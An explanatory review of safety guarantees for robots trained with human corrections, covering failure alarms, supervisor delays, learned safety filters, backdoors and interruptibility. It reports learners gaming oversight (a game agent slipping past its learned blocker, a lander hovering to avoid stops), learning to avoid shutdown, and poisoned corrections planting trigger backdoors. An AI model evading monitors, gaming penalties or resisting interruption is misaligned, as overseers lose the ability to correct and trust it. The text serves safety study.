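An alarm that doesn't sound until the robot reaches the unsafe situation also counts as a success, though that may be too late for anyone to respond. For an earlier warning, either the person has to stop episodes while harm is still avoidable, or the program has to mark a moment several steps before each failure.

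Feldman and colleagues first tested the alarm on a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, whose controller didn't know where the obstacles were. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 marked failures and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the alarm stopped every dangerous flight before a collision in a 50-flight test. In another test, a neural network used camera images to steer a simulated quadcopter through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45. Across 20 random splits of these flights into training and test sets, the average miss rate stayed within the permitted level.

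### Why acting on the warning can break it

If the policy is improved by forbidding the robot to enter the marked region, every remaining failure will happen outside that region, where the alarm does not sound. The alarm would then miss 100% of the new failures, even though its threshold was correct for the old policy.

Feldman and colleagues saw this effect in simulation. When they made the quadcopter's controller avoid the region, collisions fell only from 52% to 32%, and the remaining ones clustered at the corners of obstacles. Their alternative uses the original controller until its planned path triggers the alarm, then switches to a backup controller that steers towards a recorded safe flight. Until the switch, the robot behaves as it did when the person marked the failures, so the alarm remains valid. With this method, collisions fell to 14%.

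The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the switch. If the backup always worked, a permitted miss rate of 10% would leave collisions in about 5% of flights (0.10 × 0.52 = 0.052). Feldman and colleagues call this estimate a heuristic, and the results from a larger set of simulated flights came close to it.

The researchers then tested the method on a real quadcopter. One of them watched 100 simulated flights and marked 52 as unsafe, for example because the quadcopter flew through a ladder or too close to a table. The team made 30 real flights with the backup controller, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The quadcopter flew higher above the table and stopped going through the ladder, though its danger score occasionally rose above the threshold. Thirty flights could not confirm the target failure rate of 5% at 95% confidence, because even with no failures the true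 rate could have been as high as 9.5%.

Smaller changes in the policy also weaken the guarantee. If d measures how far the new pattern of failures differs from the old one, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, the limit on the miss rate becomes

ε + [N / (N + 1)] × (2d − d²)

With 25 marked failures and ε = 5%, changing a tenth of the failures (d = 0.1) raises the limit from 5% to 23%, which is a worst case. In simulation, the miss rate stayed near 5% when familiar kinds of failure became more or less common, but rose sharply when a new kind appeared.

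After each correction and update, a team would therefore need newly marked failures to restore the original guarantee. Failures take longer to collect as the robot improves. Collecting 25 takes about 50 episodes if the robot fails in half of them, but about 500 if it fails in 5%.

### Carrying a guarantee through an update

An alternative is to add a safety margin that covers the effect of changing the robot's plan. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study a car near a pedestrian who reacts to how it drives. After each set of runs, they calculate how far the pedestrian strays from a predicted path. Before changing the car's plan, they add to that distance the most that the new plan could shift the pedestrian's movement.

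Suppose hands stay within 10 centimetres of where the pouring robot predicts in 90% of episodes. If the next policy could change a hand's position by at most 2 centimetres, the robot plans with a margin of 12 centimetres. After running the new policy, it can measure again and perhaps reduce the margin.

This gives a guarantee for every version, but it requires knowing how strongly people can react to a change in the robot. A person startled by a slightly faster arm may jerk their hand much further than 2 centimetres. The first policy must also already be safe. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence in the calibration, the formula requires at least 150 runs of each policy, far more than TIDE collects between checkpoints.

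The chance of error also accumulates over repeated updates. If each calibration has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong calibration in ten updates is about 40% if the errors are independent, and could be as high as 50% otherwise.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the same idea to controllers based on barrier functions, where a threshold measured under one policy again needs an added offset before it is used with the next. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to groups of robots and points out that some rival methods offer a weaker guarantee, which holds only as a long-run average. ConformalDAgger's coverage guarantee also holds only as a long-run average.

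### Combining safeguards

Suppose 5% of the pouring robot's episodes contain a hazard, such as a hand moving under the spout. A monitor misses 10% of hazards, and the supervisor reacts too late to 20%. Harm occurs only if both fail, so its rate is

hazard rate × monitor's miss rate × chance that the supervisor is late when the monitor misses

If the monitor and the supervisor fail independently, the supervisor is late in 20% of the cases the monitor misses, and harm occurs in 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.1% of episodes. If the supervisor is late every time the monitor misses, harm occurs in 0.5% of episodes. At 100 pours a day, the first rate means one injury every ten days and the second means one every two days.

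It is risky to assume that the monitor and the supervisor fail independently. Steam can hide a hand from both the camera and the supervisor, and a supervisor who has come to rely on the alarm may look away until it sounds. Without evidence on how the two kinds of failure overlap, 0.5% is the figure to plan with. Ordinary use provides this evidence slowly, because the monitor misses a hazard in only 0.5% of episodes, or about five in a thousand pours. A team could learn more by staging hazards with cold water and switching the alarm off in some trials.

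Both figures also depend on the current policy. An update that halves the number of hazards may leave mostly unfamiliar ones. If the monitor then misses 40% of them, the supervisor's 20% becomes the smaller failure rate, and the worst case with full overlap is 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.5%, the same limit on harm as before the update.

A fixed barrier-function filter avoids this problem for the limits it covers. SafeAdapt and the proofs for stable motions and for Safe MPC Alignment also allow the model to change, but only in the ways they describe.

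| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | Does it survive a model update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation bound | Average cost of a policy trained on demonstrations | A known error rate in the expert's situations | Only with a newly measured error rate |
| DAgger bound | Average cost of some policy in the training sequence | Expert labels where the robot goes, a no-regret learner, recoverable mistakes | Yes, but not for each version |
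| RIFT | Takeover rate after training | Exact training and a supervisor with a fixed rule | Yes, for updates made this way |
| Stable motion | No new resting points and no endless drift away | Invertible changes in a bounded region away from the goal | Yes, for corrections of this form |
| Safe MPC Alignment | Number of corrections needed to learn a limit | Suitable features, well-directed corrections made before danger | Yes, for changes to the limit's weights |
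| ConformalDAgger | Long-run share of expert actions inside the robot's range | Random feedback with a known probability | Yes, as a long-run average |
| Conformal warning | Share of unsafe episodes without an alarm | New failures resemble the marked ones | No |
| Conformal margin with an allowance | Chance of staying inside the margin under each policy | A safe start and a known limit on people's reactions | Yes, within the allowance |
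| Barrier-function filter | A stated limit at every step | A correct motion model, sound sensing, an available safe action | Yes |
| SafeAdapt | Safe choices in listed situations | A complete, finite list and a policy that starts safe | Yes, inside the certified region |

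## How do these arrangements fail?

### Supervisors react late

People rarely react in much less than 0.8 seconds. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that a person took an average of 0.8 seconds to judge a single moment of a slowed-down video game while watching closely and doing nothing else. In that time, a robot arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 0.4 metres, far enough to carry a pitcher off the edge of a small table.

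Studies of automated driving give the best evidence on takeovers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time ran from a warning or hazard to the driver's first action. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, these times average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A robot arm moving at 0.5 metres a second would cover 1.36 metres in 2.72 seconds.

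A safety margin based on the mean takeover time would be too short, because some people take much longer than average. Test drivers averaged only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by car makers, but they may have been expecting trouble.

Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, when they aren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when they have taken over before. Sounds and vibrations also help. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to a 64.7% reduction in takeover time and head-up displays to a 14.8% reduction.

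An alert has to come early enough for the driver to respond. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes an experiment in which drivers detected 49% of hazards when they had six seconds to take over, and 29% when they had three. In real-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane. Drivers may dismiss very early alerts as false alarms, so Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a moderate buffer.

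A robot arm can often stop and wait for its supervisor, but a humanoid that stops mid-stride may fall over. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) train a stopping policy together with estimates of whether a stop will succeed from the robot's current position. Even when these estimates show that it is too late to stop, they can't make a late stop safe. Gao and colleagues make the same point about safety monitors in general, which prevent harm only if someone or something can act on a detected fault in time.

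### Attention fades as the robot improves

A supervisor who sees an error every few minutes has a reason to keep watching, but after a week without one may be looking at a phone. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) calls this the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at monitoring the automation and responding when it fails.

A supervisor's fading attention can cancel out the robot's improvement. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous error in 10% of pours and the supervisor misses 5% of those errors, so 0.5% of pours end in harm. If training cuts errors to 1% of pours but the supervisor now misses half of them, 0.5% of pours still end in harm.

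Errors are hardest to catch when they come without warning. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* describes a driving experiment in which 75% of participants failed to keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off silently. A learned policy can fail just as silently, because it keeps producing actions whether or not they make sense.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports lapses by people supervising a simulated car. Some didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. The researchers also assumed that supervisors become less attentive as the policy improves, so they asked for later takeovers as training went on. Because they built this assumption into the experiment, their results don't measure how quickly attention fades.

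Supervising several robots divides attention further. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators who watch camera feeds for long periods or respond to alerts, and notes that a poor interface can direct their attention to the wrong place. Even with a perfect interface, robots would sometimes have to wait for help. Suppose one person supervises ten robots, and each needs 30 seconds of help every ten minutes. The other nine robots occupy about 45% of the supervisor's time, so nearly half of all requests must wait. This may be acceptable for robots that can pause safely, but not for a robot that has already started pouring a liquid.

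A team can measure how often its supervisors miss faults by staging harmless ones, such as filling the robot's pitcher with cold water and having it reach for the wrong mug. However, supervisors who know about the tests may watch more closely than usual.

### Can a program take over the watching?

Saunders and colleagues tried to relieve the supervisor by training a program to imitate the supervisor's decisions. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

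A learner played each game by trial and error while a person checked every action before it took effect. If an action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over the checking permanently, and the game then ran at full speed.

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learner still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them.

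An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker kept deaths rare for the first 16 million frames, but they then rose almost to the level without oversight. Dying at the right moment let the learner replay the first level, where it scored more easily than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the learner found another. It waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The learner didn't need to intend to deceive the Blocker, since it found the gap through random exploration and the extra points reinforced the behavior. A robot that learns by trial and error could find gaps in a learned safety filter in the same way.

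The method also becomes more expensive as the learner gets safer. The time a person has to spend is

time per judgement × moments watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of watching, at 0.8 seconds per moment and one attempt every 166 moments. Once the learner had mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 moments. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

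These games were also an easy case, because the person could slow them down and avert each catastrophe at the last moment. A supervisor can't slow down falling water, and blocking the robot's next action won't help if the robot has already let go of the pitcher.

Later systems also intervene automatically but respond differently after an alarm. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a classifier that detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. The scheduler of Lin and colleagues automates most interventions but keeps human takeover as a backup, so it can still fail if the supervisor is slow or distracted.

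### How corrections can teach the wrong thing

Takeovers teach a robot to recover from trouble more than to avoid it, and late takeovers make this worse. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of late takeovers on a simulated humanoid, using a program to supply the corrections because the humanoid was too difficult for people to control. With the same amount of correction data, policies trained on very late takeovers had about three times as many episodes cut short as those trained on prompt ones.

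One remedy is to have supervisors rate how late each takeover was, on a four-level scale from a minor mistake to a crash the supervisor couldn't prevent. A program then compares stretches of driving. If a tolerant supervisor stepped in during one stretch, and an equally or less tolerant one let another pass, the first stretch was probably worse. The program uses these comparisons to learn how bad each action is, and trains the policy to avoid the bad ones, including those well before the takeover.

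On a simulated highway, 34% of this method's episodes ended in a crash or with the car leaving the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. This method also learned from unsupervised drives, and without them its failure rate was 50%. Expert Intervention Learning, which treats the supervisor's inaction as approval, failed in every episode because the supervisor intervened late, so the mistakes made before then counted as approved. At an intersection, this method's failure rate was 40%, only slightly lower than HG-DAgger's 45%.

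The method depends on supervisors accurately judging how late their corrections are. When the team replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough target values, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%.

**Keeping only successes.** Many systems, including TIDE, discard failed episodes so that the policy won't copy them. Suppose the pouring robot takes a route along the table's edge in half its episodes and drops the pitcher in 20% of those, while its other route never fails. Out of 100 episodes, the filter keeps 40 along the edge and 50 along the other route. A policy that copies this data will still choose the edge 44% of the time, and 34% of the time after three such rounds. If a supervisor rescues every dropped pitcher, all 100 episodes count as successes, and the filter doesn't discourage the edge route.

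The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one method of each kind. Hi-ORS discards episodes with a negative reward and keeps successful corrections. APO keeps the robot's actions from before a takeover but marks them as undesirable, so the policy can learn from the mistake. Marking the actions preserves more information, but it relies on the person taking over soon after the mistake.

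**Supervisors differ in when they step in.** In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could step in once per recording by giving the robot a new destination. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Because everyone watched the same recordings, the difference came from the participants and not from the robot's behaviour.

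A program trained on decisions from both novices and experts would learn from conflicting examples, because a novice might reject a movement that an expert accepted. If the novices left halfway through a project, the robot would also seem to improve, because the remaining supervisors would reject fewer movements. Recording who supervised each episode lets a program learn a separate threshold for each person, but from less data. The study had only five experienced participants and didn't train a robot on their decisions.

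**Careless and malicious corrections.** After the Road Runner failure, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes looking for mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. Correcting these and retraining cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level. A few careless labels can therefore do a lot of damage, especially when the learner keeps searching for mislabeled situations.

A malicious supervisor could deliberately teach a robot to misbehave. Li, Yin and colleagues warn in their survey that robot policies often learn from unvetted sources, and they describe backdoors, in which poisoned data trains a policy to misbehave only when a trigger appears. For example, an attacker might correct the robot normally except when a certain red mug is on the table. Giving corrections extra weight in training makes such an attack easier. In TIDE's screwdriver-bit task, 48 seconds of human control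 supplied about 42% of the training examples, so an attacker might need less than a minute at the controls.

Teams can limit the damage by requiring supervisors to identify themselves, capping each person's share of the training data and reviewing unusual corrections before training. Restoring an old checkpoint removes a backdoor only if the checkpoint predates the attack. Testing may not reveal the backdoor, because the robot behaves well until the trigger appears. The survey describes VLA-Forget, a method meant to remove an unwanted behaviour from a trained policy while preserving its other abilities, but someone has to discover the behaviour first.

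### How a narrow fix erases old skills

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills. When a team trains the pouring robot on a hundred examples of removing lids, the changes to those weights can also affect how it grips the handle. If the new examples include no difficult grips, training on them won't correct the damage. In SafeAdapt's Frozen Lake tests, a player retrained on a new layout fell into holes in nine out of ten episodes on the old one.

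Forgetting can happen even without a new task. After the Pong learner had mastered the game, it still sometimes tried to enter the forbidden zone, and the Blocker had to stop it. Saunders and colleagues measured how often this happened with training switched on and off:

| How the learner chose actions | Attempts per episode, still training | Attempts per episode, training off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
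| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The learner kept attempting the forbidden action even when it always took its most probable action, so random choice alone can't explain the attempts. They stopped only when training stopped as well. While training continued, the probability that the learner's policy gave the forbidden action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3. As the learner got better at avoiding the zone, its recent experience contained fewer examples of the penalty. It then drifted back toward the zone, tried the action and relearned to avoid it. For the same reason, a learner never stopped causing catastrophes when a person blocked it only at the start of training and it received only penalties afterwards.

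The usual way to keep a robot from forgetting earlier training is to mix old recordings, including recordings of danger, into each update. This preserves only the skills and responses to hazards that the recordings cover. Freezing the policy between tested updates prevents forgetting while the robot works, but the next update can still erase something it learned. A robot that learns continuously needs a separate safeguard that doesn't change as the robot learns.

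### When the supervisor makes risky actions look safe

A robot that learns from outcomes may value a risky route too highly because someone has always rescued it. Suppose the route along the table's edge takes 50 steps and the robot slips in 40% of attempts. A route across the middle takes 80 steps, with slips in 5%. The supervisor catches nine out of ten slips and completes the pour without losing time. With a reward of 1 for a full mug and γ at 0.99, the average values are:

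| Route | Value with the supervisor | Value without the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Across the middle | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Training under supervision favours the edge, and the robot will start dropping pitchers when the supervisor leaves. Until then, its record looks excellent.

There is little direct evidence on how often real robots learn this. Luo and colleagues warn of a similar effect from long rescues in HIL-SERL, where success after a takeover inflates the estimated value of the situation before it. The results with training switched off suggest that the Pong learner's repeated attempts came from forgetting rather than from reliance on the Blocker.

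One remedy is to score a rescued episode by what would probably have happened without the rescue, for example by ending it at the takeover with no reward. Another is to test the robot without help where failure is harmless, such as with a plastic pitcher of cold water. If its success rate drops sharply, the robot was relying on the supervisor more than the training record suggested. Subtracting a penalty for each takeover is simpler, but it can cause another problem.

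### Avoiding the correction instead of the error

A penalty for takeovers rewards any behaviour that prevents them, including behaviour that doesn't do the task. The clearest example is the simulated lander that stayed in the air to avoid emergency stops. Pronovost and colleagues explain this failure by considering how many behaviours would avoid every takeover.

If the supervisor took over whenever the robot's action differed from their own, the robot could avoid takeovers only by acting as the supervisor would, so learning to avoid them would teach it the task. But if the supervisor steps in only to prevent one dangerous action, thousands of behaviours avoid takeovers, and most of them are useless. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, among these behaviours, RLIF acts like a learner whose reward is always zero, so the reward doesn't favour landing over hovering. RIFT addresses this by keeping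 the robot close to its earlier policy, which helps only if that policy was already useful.

### Which learners are indifferent to being stopped?

Another approach is to keep interruptions from affecting what the robot values. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for fetching boxes is therefore 0.5, ignoring the walk outside, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person wanted to keep the robot dry and didn't mean to discourage it from fetching boxes.

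Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, not as part of the world it is learning about. Whether the interruption then biases learning depends on how the robot updates its values. They compare two standard algorithms:

- **Q-learning** moves the value of an action towards r + γ × (value of the best next action).
- **Sarsa** moves it towards r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken).

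Suppose the robot is outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and the action forced on it in the rain is worth 0. With γ close to 1, Q-learning estimates the value of going outside at about 1, however often it rains, because its update uses the best available action. Sarsa's update includes the forced action half the time, which gives an estimate of about 0.5, so the robot learns to sort boxes instead. Sarsa avoids this problem if its update after an interruption uses an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

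The proof for these two algorithms has demanding conditions:

- The world has a finite number of situations, and the robot can eventually get from any of them to any other. A smashed pitcher breaks this condition.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.
- The reward correctly describes the task.
- The program stores a separate value for each situation and action, whereas most robots use neural networks to estimate these values.

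The result is also about the long run. The bias from interruptions vanishes eventually, but the proof doesn't say how soon.

The condition on exploration conflicts with an emergency stop that always works, because the robot might never find out what happens after some actions. In the proof, the robot may therefore ignore some stops at first, but it must obey them more reliably over time. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring a stop after t steps is 1 / log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. A stop button on a real robot, such as one that handles hot water, has to work every time. That means giving up the proof's guarantee or letting the robot explore the missing actions in simulation.

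Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner that no computer could run. They leave open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made indifferent to interruption.

Indifference also prevents a robot from learning from being stopped. If its reward counts only full mugs, an indifferent robot will keep trying to pour near people's hands, however often someone stops it. The robot has to get the information in a stop another way, such as through a new limit in its safety filter or a human-reviewed change to its reward.

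### What a falling takeover rate can mean

Teams often judge progress by how rarely the supervisor steps in, and some training programs stop when the takeover rate falls below a threshold. But the rate depends on the day and the supervisor as well as the robot:

takeover rate = share of hard pours × chance of an error in a hard pour × chance the supervisor steps in

Suppose the robot makes dangerous errors only in hard pours. Starting from the first row below, three different changes each halve the takeover rate:

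| Situation | Hard pours | Errors in hard pours | Errors the supervisor catches | Takeover rate | Uncaught errors, all pours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 50% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Better robot | 20% | 25% | 90% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Easier day | 10% | 50% | 90% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Less watchful supervisor | 20% | 50% | 45% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

With the less watchful supervisor, the takeover rate falls, which looks like progress, but uncaught errors become more than five times as common. The rate also falls on the easier day, though the robot hasn't changed and its errors will return when the pours are hard again. It would also fall if the robot learned to leave the pitcher on the table.

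A team can separate these explanations by giving every checkpoint the same set of hard pours, with cold water and no help, and counting completed pours as well as errors. It can also have a second person review a random sample of recordings for errors the supervisor missed. Both checks take time, and a fixed set of tests gradually becomes less like the robot's real work.

Accident reports would measure harm more directly, but public reports that trace an injury to a robot's correction or model update are hard to find. That is weak evidence of safety, since most of these systems have worked only in laboratories or under close supervision. Tracing such an accident would require a record of which checkpoint was running, who was supervising, what action the policy output and how the safety filter changed it. The EU's record-keeping rule may not require such a record for a pouring policy that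 its maker describes as automation.
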